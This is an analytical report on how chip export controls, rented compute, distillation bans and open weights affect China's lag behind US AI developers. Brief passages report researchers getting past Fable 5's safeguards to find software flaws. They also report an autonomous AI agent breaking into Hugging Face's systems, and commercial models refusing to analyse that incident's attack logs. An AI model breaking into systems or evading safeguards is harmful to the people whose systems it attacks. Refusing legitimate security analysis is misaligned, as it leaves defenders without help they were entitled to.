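Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. By their equation, a developer with GPT-4.5's methods but a tenth of its compute would have scored about 71 percent.

Compute mattered much less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained about a third of the differences in performance. Developer-specific methods explained around 14 percent, shared methods less than 10 percent, and factors specific to individual models nearly half. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. These results support James Sanders's view that a shortage of chips hinders developers trying to lead more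 than those trying to follow.

The data have some weaknesses. Companies keep the compute behind their closed models secret, so those figures are outsiders' estimates. The main analysis also leaves out models trained to reason at length. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute. A developer can also look efficient because it distilled stronger models, so some of the "secret sauce" may be copied from them.

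A chip shortage could also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need chips to test them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that only an extreme shortage would have this effect. He estimated the computing power used in the research that introduced each of 36 methods in the main training runs of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers with only eight H100s could have developed about half of them. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight much older chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's progress in methods.

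That conclusion may be too strong. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in large models. He also had no data on closed companies or on the training that follows the main run. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also been doubling every year. If this continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, slightly more than a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

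The two studies are compatible. A follower with few chips can still invent and adopt better methods, but a leader with the same methods and ten times the chips will have the better model.

### Converting lost compute into months

A rough formula can translate lost compute into lag. McGuire reports that the compute in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. Multiplied together, they make the frontier's effective compute grow about 12.6-fold a year. A follower that has the same methods but only 1/R of the leader's compute is then behind by

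lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(12.6).

| Share of its training compute that a follower loses | Added lag |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 6.6 months |
| 90% | 10.9 months |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can train a model as good as the leader's from 11 months earlier. The lag is this short because the frontier moves fast. If progress is now faster than these growth rates imply, each loss of compute sets the follower back fewer months. If the follower also falls behind in methods, the lag is longer.

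### The size of the compute gap

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because its chips are weaker. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, which probably omit many smuggled chips and don't attribute to China the chips its companies rent abroad.

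In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the rooftop cooling equipment, then used that to estimate the number of chips. They put the campus's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

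| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| National share of AI compute | 7 to 8 times |
| Largest data centre against one of China's largest | 14 times |
| Compute in the chips produced in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | 25 times |
| Cloud companies' investment in AI data centres, late 2025 | 7 times |

The national ratio is much smaller than the ratio between the two chipmakers because China also uses many Nvidia chips. If developers in both countries devoted the same share of their compute to training, the formula would put China nine to ten months behind, but the measured gap is closer to six. Rented chips and copying could explain the difference, as could Chinese companies using a larger share of their compute for training and less for serving customers.

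Evidence about smuggling comes mostly from individual cases, which can't be added up to a national total. Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia B300 chips, which the United States bans from export there. Stan (2026) notes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, with the computing power of about 640 H100s. That is too little to train a frontier model, so deals like this matter only if there are many of them.

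In July, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with the similar GB300 chip and of using others in Thailand, possibly for training. The use of servers in Thailand may not have involved smuggling. Chinese companies had long treated renting chips abroad as legal, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says the US government's new account of the earlier rules is contestable.

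### Replacing chips with better methods

Better methods are the quickest substitute for chips. If they cut the compute needed to train a given model threefold each year, a follower that loses half its chips must wait less than eight months before it can train the same model on the other half. But a method narrows the gap only if the follower has it and the leader doesn't. The leader is improving its methods too, so the frontier will have advanced by the time the follower can train that model.

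Z.AI may have found a way to make up for having fewer chips. On 23 November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, which it says has a new design that lets a model with 750 billion parameters perform like one with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the computing power needed for training fell in the same proportion, the design would offset the loss of 60 to 75 percent of the company's chips until its rivals adopted something similar. This is a developer's claim about its own product, made while a much larger Z.AI model was behind schedule.

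Scarcity doesn't seem to have made Chinese developers more efficient as a group, at least up to early 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimated developer effects that put Alibaba's Qwen models at about 7 times the efficiency of small developers' models and DeepSeek's at 2.3 times, compared with roughly 10 times for OpenAI's and 9 times for Anthropic's. These figures are imprecise, especially for the American companies, but they don't support the idea that scarcity has given China better methods than America's.

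### Replacing them with Chinese chips

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's main chip that year, the Ascend 950, is a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. If all 1.5 million chips were Ascend 950s, they would provide as much computing power as 750,000 H100s.

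Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, in both the speed of its chips and the total compute it produces. The main obstacle is the ban on advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Without them, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia, and Chinese versions probably won't be ready until after 2030.

Huawei is trying to compensate. It is building larger chips, which leads to more defects, and simplifying the arithmetic they perform. It plans to link 8,192 chips into one system, though distant chips in a system that large exchange data more slowly than the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's systems. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't have this before 2030, about two years after Nvidia's do.

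Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to how many chips it can make in China. By March 2026 it had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B, according to Cottier and Bye. The 910C contains two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and the 910B contains one, so these sales used about 2.4 million dies. TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei by the end of 2024, according to McGuire, so in principle Huawei could have built all of those chips without any dies from SMIC. Production in 2026 is therefore the first good test of China's own capacity. So far Huawei is ahead of McGuire's central case, which assumed one million chips for the year. His aggressive case assumed two million, but even then the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027.

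Imported H200s could fill the gap much sooner. McGuire calculated that three million of them would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. That much compute is about four times Huawei's output for 2026, so Beijing would give up a lot by keeping the chips out to protect Huawei. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that H200 sales would hardly change the balance because American companies are moving on to newer chips. Given the quantities involved, that view is plausible only if Beijing or the American limits keep the number of imported chips low.

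### Renting chips abroad

Renting has probably replaced more of the missing compute than Huawei chips have. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), foreign data centres give Chinese companies the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, and a forecast from before the November rule put the figure at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Information, cited by Cornelißen, reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

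Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest. This estimate comes from anonymous sources and describes the worst case, but it is plausible, because a company that lost half of its compute would need twice as long to train a model of the planned size.

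The effect on the gap depends on how good the delayed models are. Even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as the last one did, doubling the time between releases to 12 months adds three months to Moonshot's average lag, because the lag grows between releases. If each model brings only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall about six months further behind every year. A smaller K4, finished sooner, would probably add less to the lag.

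Moonshot has been looking for other suppliers. CNBC reported that it wanted at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). That would equal about 20,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted to serve customers but also asked about training. The November rule also covers Europe, and 8,000 chips are about 24 times its threshold, so the move would still require a licence.

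A Chinese company could also rent fewer than 330 B200s from each of 25 unconnected data centres. These could serve customers well, because separate sites can answer separate requests, but they would be poorly suited to a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. If companies respond this way, the rule will slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

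Middlemen are harder for the US government to deal with. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. The November rule depends on what the supplier knows about its customers, and a chain of middlemen can hide who those customers are. The Bureau now requires data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership, and has threatened further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. It is too early to tell how well this will work because existing suppliers have until February to apply.

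| Response | How much it can replace | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | All of the loss for a fixed level of ability, but little of the lag unless the leader lacks them | Months |
| Chinese chips | About 750,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, most of which already have users | Slowly until at least 2030 |
| Renting abroad | About one million H100 equivalents before the new rule, an unknown share of them after it | Months, if licences or middlemen allow it |

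### Do chip controls widen the gap?

McGuire argues that they do. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, methods and electricity, so the controls protect the only real American advantage. Some Chinese developers agree. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), told a conference in Beijing that the truth might be that "the gap is actually widening", according to GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*. His opinion carries some weight because a founder has little commercial reason to play down his own industry, although he may have been hoping for government help. Measured lags did not clearly grow during the rest of the year, but they might have shrunk more without the controls.

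ITIF argues the opposite, that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and cost American companies revenue. The effect on self-sufficiency depends on the control. A ban on finished chips protects Huawei from Nvidia, but the ban on lithography machines limits how many chips Huawei can make. The chip ban alone might well have backfired by now. With both in force, Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers do little to raise its output. ITIF's argument will become much stronger if China learns to build lithography machines itself.

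The revenue argument looks weak while chips are scarce. After the November rule, Asian data centres began offering their capacity to American customers. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. If the rule caused the fall, the owners of those data centres are bearing some of its cost, and American developers are getting slightly cheaper compute. Retaliation could hurt the leader more. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures just before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

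The compute formula gives a rough estimate of the controls' overall effect so far. Before they began, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If China would otherwise have had that share of the world's AI compute instead of 10 percent, its developers would have two to two and a half times as much computing power and would be three to four months closer to the frontier. This probably overestimates the effect of American rules, since Nvidia's revenue included chips for video games and Beijing would have favoured Chinese chips to some extent anyway. But chip controls have very likely widened the gap.

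### Own progress after one year and after five

In the simple model of catching up, a chip shortage mainly slows the follower's own progress. Suppose that leading Chinese developers rent between a third and a half of their training compute, and that licences, middlemen and small contracts let them keep half of what they rent. They would then lose 17 to 25 percent of their training compute, which would add about a month to their lag. Over the year to November 2027, they would make about 0.1 units less progress a month than under the earlier rules. If they rented half of their training compute and lost all of that half, the monthly reduction would be nearly 0.3 units. Little of this slowdown will be visible before spring 2027, because suppliers have until February to get licences and some of the next models are already in training.

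Over five years, the result depends on whether China's compute grows as fast as America's. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year. If American compute keeps that pace and Chinese compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the ratio between them quadruples in five years. That adds 6.6 months of lag, which again means about 0.1 units less progress a month. If Huawei instead stays four years behind Nvidia and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stops rising. China's progress then returns to about its earlier speed, but the lag it has already built up remains.

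The controls would speed up China's own progress in the end only if China had large numbers of advanced lithography machines before about 2030, or if the shortage of chips led its developers to discover a training method that American companies could not soon copy.

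## Denying access to models, and the response by distillation

A developer that is short of chips can save some computing power through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. American AI companies forbid competitors from doing this, and they got better at stopping it in 2026. How much that widens the capability gap depends on how much followers gain from distillation and whether they can find another model to learn from.

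### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows. In classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced in 2015, developers train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce all of these probabilities from a stronger model, the teacher. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training makes this sum over all tokens as small as possible:

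loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v).

Suppose that after the words "the doctor picked up the", the teacher model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "phone", 30 percent to "chart" and 10 percent to all other tokens combined. From this one example, the student model learns that "chart" is half as likely as "phone" and that nearly every other token is wrong.

Customers of a closed model can't do this, because its paid interface doesn't show them all the probabilities, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* They get only the text, in this case perhaps the word "phone". They can still train a student to give a high probability to whatever the teacher wrote:

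loss = −ln q(token the teacher wrote).

This equals the full sum when averaged over enough answers to the same question, because the teacher writes each token in proportion to its probability. The student can therefore learn the same thing but needs many more examples.

Besides final answers, the text can include worked solutions and records of tool use that show which files a model opened, which commands it ran and how it recovered from errors. A customer can also have the teacher write practice problems or grade the student's work. But leading developers hide the most useful text. OpenAI doesn't normally show customers its models' internal reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Lambert.

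### What a teacher can't supply

Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can't copy a whole model, but it lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of training. The follower still has to do the large training run, or pretraining, itself. Distilled text helps most just after pretraining, when developers train the model on examples of good reasoning and good answers.

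The next stage is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to come from the model itself, because this stage strengthens or corrects what it already tends to do. Generating them takes most of the computing power in this stage, and Lambert points out that another model's text can't replace them.

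Distilled examples still help start this process. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 16 attempts will then contain a success only 1.6 percent of the time, and the model will learn almost nothing from the other batches. If a teacher's examples raise the success rate to 5 percent, 56 percent of batches will contain a success. From there the model improves mostly through its own attempts and relies less and less on the teacher.

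A follower without a teacher can start the process by paying experts to write solutions, as American developers do, or by generating a huge number of attempts and training on the few that succeed, which takes more compute. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model can learn to reason without any worked examples. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, although R1-Zero's reasoning was harder to read than that of R1, which started from examples.

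### Imitation since 2023

Early attempts to imitate closed models had disappointing results. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mainly picked up its style. They barely improved on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more by building better underlying models.

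Imitation worked much better once the students were stronger and the examples contained long reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions from R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores with the teacher's:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Other mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
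|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student got 95 percent of its teacher's score on the easier mathematics test but only 69 percent on the science test. According to Epoch AI, about four billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation.

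A competitor distilling a closed model would probably gain less than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning to train on. In both DeepSeek's results and the 2023 study, the student models improved at what the examples covered, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks without being as good in general. If so, distillation shrinks the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in general capability.

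### The bans and the disclosed campaigns

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict customers everywhere from training competing models on their output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Anthropic also bans Chinese-owned companies. Chinese developers have nonetheless obtained large amounts of text from American models.

Anthropic has disclosed the most detail about this:

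| Who, according to Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

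The first three figures total more than 16 million exchanges and come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The Alibaba figure covers 22 April to 5 June and comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators, as Reuters reported in The Standard.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), put the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more. That total leaves out more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic tied to Moonshot in September (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Adding them brings the total to between 64 and 68 million, depending on whether the September figure includes the 3.4 million from February.

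Outsiders can't check these counts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusations. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity on their own services, as Toner told the Senate. Chinese companies almost certainly distil American models on a large scale, even if some of the numbers or attributions are wrong.

The MiniMax campaign also shows how fast a follower can react to a new release. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

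Much Chinese distillation has little to do with building frontier models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of them about using American models to train smaller, cheaper ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve a Qwen model. Chinese government agencies encourage distillation in general to bring AI into manufacturing. Blocking this kind of use would slow the spread of AI through China's economy more than it would slow progress on China's best models.

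### Replies from China

Alibaba had not publicly addressed the accusation in Anthropic's letter by early July, according to Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic’s Claude Code as of July 10* (2026). It did order its employees to stop using Anthropic's tools, citing security risks.

The sharpest dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios of the White House said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that Washington had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come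 out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

The dates partly support the ministry's last argument. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, which gave Moonshot only about 18 days of access before it released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot must have done most of K3's pretraining earlier, so most of K3's ability can't have come from Fable 5. But MiniMax's quick switch suggests that 18 days would have been long enough to collect examples for the last stages of training.

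Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the Chinese case at greater length. The article points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known early models on text from OpenAI's systems and nobody called it theft, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These are valid points about fairness, but they don't help to estimate how much distillation helps. A more useful argument is that distillation can't transfer the design of a network, so DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts, for example, count as its own progress.

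### What distillation is worth in months

In Interconnects, Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns disclosed in February, and the Alibaba-linked operators collected 290 to 720 billion. The developers of Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. Even if Alibaba had thrown away nine tenths of what the operators collected, it would have had more tokens than Olmo 3's developers used.

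But the amount of text is a poor guide to its value. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to at most four billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. About the same amount of text from R1 greatly improved the small Qwen models, because they had little training in long reasoning, while DeepSeek had been producing its own reasoning data for more than a year. A teacher model helps a developer most when the developer lacks a skill altogether. Using the text well is also hard, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher's output unexpectedly made the student worse.

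Experts and officials disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary factor. Lambert doesn't consider it crucial to the later stages of Chinese companies' training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time lag. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions, also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain.

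The history of the gap doesn't fit the US official's view very well. On the chart in SCSP's report, China's deficit on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June and to Moonshot in September came after most of that narrowing. DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models earlier, since Microsoft researchers reportedly saw people linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data in 2024. SCSP cautions that China's own progress can't be separated from the effect of distillation using these scores.

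Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower approach the frontier's general ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Part of its evidence is that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. By the formula that converts compute into lag, a threefold saving equals 5.2 months and a fivefold saving 7.6 months.

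Losing access to American models would set a follower back less than this. The follower could buy solutions from human experts or learn from other Chinese models. American developers also distil their own larger models, so both sides get some of the saving. Distillation also doesn't save compute at every stage of training. If it cut compute to a fifth in stages that made up 30 percent of the total, the follower would need 76 percent as much compute overall, a saving equivalent to 1.3 months. If those stages made up half of the total, the saving would be equivalent to 2.4 months.

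Distillation therefore probably shortens the gap by one to three months for general ability, and by more for a new skill that the follower hasn't yet learned to train. If the gap is six months now, it would be seven to nine without distillation.

This value also depends on chips. Lambert points out that a chip shortage makes distillation more attractive, because the leader's chips produce the examples. Anthropic stresses that a follower needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. Both are right, since the follower still has to train on the examples with its own chips. A follower that loses the use of both the leader's chips and its own has no cheap way to replace the examples.

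### When only some leaders block distillation

In November 2026, Reuters reported the first good evidence that blocking slows followers. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. According to The Business Times, the company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, until the new rule on rented compute threatened to push the release into 2027. Before that rule, the expected delay was therefore a month or two, and the safeguards caused only part of it.

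That delay fits an estimate that losing distillation completely would set a follower back one to three months, but one late model is weak evidence. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the model Z.AI released in its place, and large models are often late for other reasons. The Just Security article argues that companies' own defences amount to triage because the companies that distil face no serious penalty. Still, the delay suggests that these defences can slow a follower even if it keeps trying.

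A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company began distilling models from Google and Meta because safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed its work, and because Google's and Meta's latest releases made them attractive substitutes.

The simple model of catching up shows how much this matters. Take the copying follower, which closes 10 percent of a five-month gap each month, and suppose that 3 of those 10 percentage points come from distillation. If every leader blocked distillation, the gap would settle at 7.1 months. Now suppose that one developer, a month behind the best, doesn't block it. The follower's monthly gain from copying is then

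0.07 × gap + 0.03 × (gap − 1),

and the gap settles at 5.3 months. Even if that developer were three months behind the best, the gap would settle at only 5.9. Most of the effect therefore depends on the last strong developer to act.

This gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. Strict checks also block legitimate customers, as Toner warns, and a company that makes its model harder to use may lose business to one that doesn't. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A White House memo that month called for more such cooperation. But sharing information doesn't make every company's safeguards equally strict, and Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's models anyway.

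Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while a model is sold through an API. A leading company could sell only finished products instead, but he doesn't expect any to give up its API soon. Chinese companies could still learn from one another's published models.

### Models that leaders hold back

A follower can't distil a model that it can't use at all. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. In principle, this restriction could show how long followers take to match a model they can't distil.

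The test lasted only about two months, because on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Even before June, followers could learn from weaker versions of Claude. Anthropic told the senators that distillation was helping China to reach Mythos Preview's abilities, although the public had no access to that model.

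Later results suggest that followers took at least several months to catch up. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview and scored 158 on the ECI, compared with 163 for Fable 5, according to SCSP. That gap is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. In hacking, Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Mythos Preview launched about that long before October, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 had matched it. If it had, holding Mythos Preview back for two months made little difference to the usual lag.

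A longer delay could matter more, partly because a leader that holds back its best model can still distil it, while its followers cannot. Lambert notes that leading companies have internal models that write training data for the models they sell. But the leader earns nothing from public sales of its best model in the meantime.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government went further on 12 June 2026, when a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order did not affect older Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

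The order was a response to a report about hacking, not to distillation. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested weaker models on the same flaws and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also identify them and reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. At least for the abilities in that report, the order didn't deny China anything, because a Chinese model already had them.

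On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

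The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, which is too short to have affected the gap noticeably. In the example above, distillation gives the copying follower 0.15 units of progress a month. Losing all of that progress for 19 days would set the follower back by about three days, and followers could still use other American models.

It is unclear whether the government could impose a longer ban. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. If the customer is right, the government would need a new law to repeat the order.

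In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order damaged trust in American AI and drove customers to Chinese open models. They note that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of such restrictions. Z.AI can't have developed the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Lost trust could still help followers over several years if it brought them customers and money for research, but nobody has yet shown that the 19-day interruption did this.

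### The likely effect on the copying rate

If the gap is six months and would be one to three months longer without distillation, ending distillation completely would cut the copying rate by 14 to 33 percent. Under the formula for the steady gap, cutting the copying rate by a seventh lengthens the gap from six months to seven, and cutting it by a third lengthens the gap to nine.

By December 2026, American companies had not come close to ending distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder, but Moonshot had found substitutes. If that continues, a cut of 5 to 10 percent is a reasonable guess, which would eventually add 0.3 to 0.7 months to a six-month gap. If Google and Meta became as strict as OpenAI and Anthropic, the cut might reach 10 to 25 percent and add 0.7 to 2 months.

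Followers would offset some of this through their own progress. If the copying rate is 0.1, a follower six months behind would have to make an extra 0.06 units of progress a month to cancel a 10 percent cut in that rate. It could pay experts for worked solutions or build more practice problems for reinforcement learning. The Fudan article predicts that a crackdown would push Chinese companies towards more basic research in the long run. Followers would find it hardest to make up for lost copying in the newest skills, such as long tasks with software tools, because few other models can yet serve as teachers.

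## Open weights as a channel and as a response

A follower that is blocked from using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can still download a Chinese model that is a few months behind them. Chinese developers publish such models partly because they are short of chips, so open weights are both a way around access restrictions and a response to them.

### What a download gives that a paid interface doesn't

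Published weights save a follower the most compute in pretraining, because it can continue training where the publisher stopped. A follower that distills a closed model can't skip that stage. If pretraining takes 70 percent of a model's training compute, a follower that starts from the weights needs only the other 30 percent to repeat the later stages in full. DeepSeek started from published weights when it distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

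Releasing weights also makes distillation more efficient, because anyone who runs the model can see all of its token probabilities. The release has to reveal the network's design, which users need to run the model.

No supplier can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, relied on such a model after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with models behind commercial interfaces, but those models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

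Large models are expensive to run even when their weights are public. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026) points out that published weights save the cost of research but not the cost of answering each request. If a follower is short of chips, published weights therefore help it build a better model more than they help it serve customers.

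### Why followers publish, and why they may stop

DeepSeek's sudden fame showed other Chinese start-ups that publishing their models attracts investors and staff, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Publishing also helps a company that is short of chips, as Moonshot was when it stopped accepting new subscribers for its K3 model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own servers.

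Developers who release open weights also benefit from other people's research. According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), researchers in both America and China experimented on Meta's Llama when it was the best open model, and their findings influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken Llama's place.

Some customers want a model that nobody can switch off, and the American order of June 2026 gave them a good reason. But a similar fear can also hurt Chinese developers. According to Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model because they worried about long-term dependence on China.

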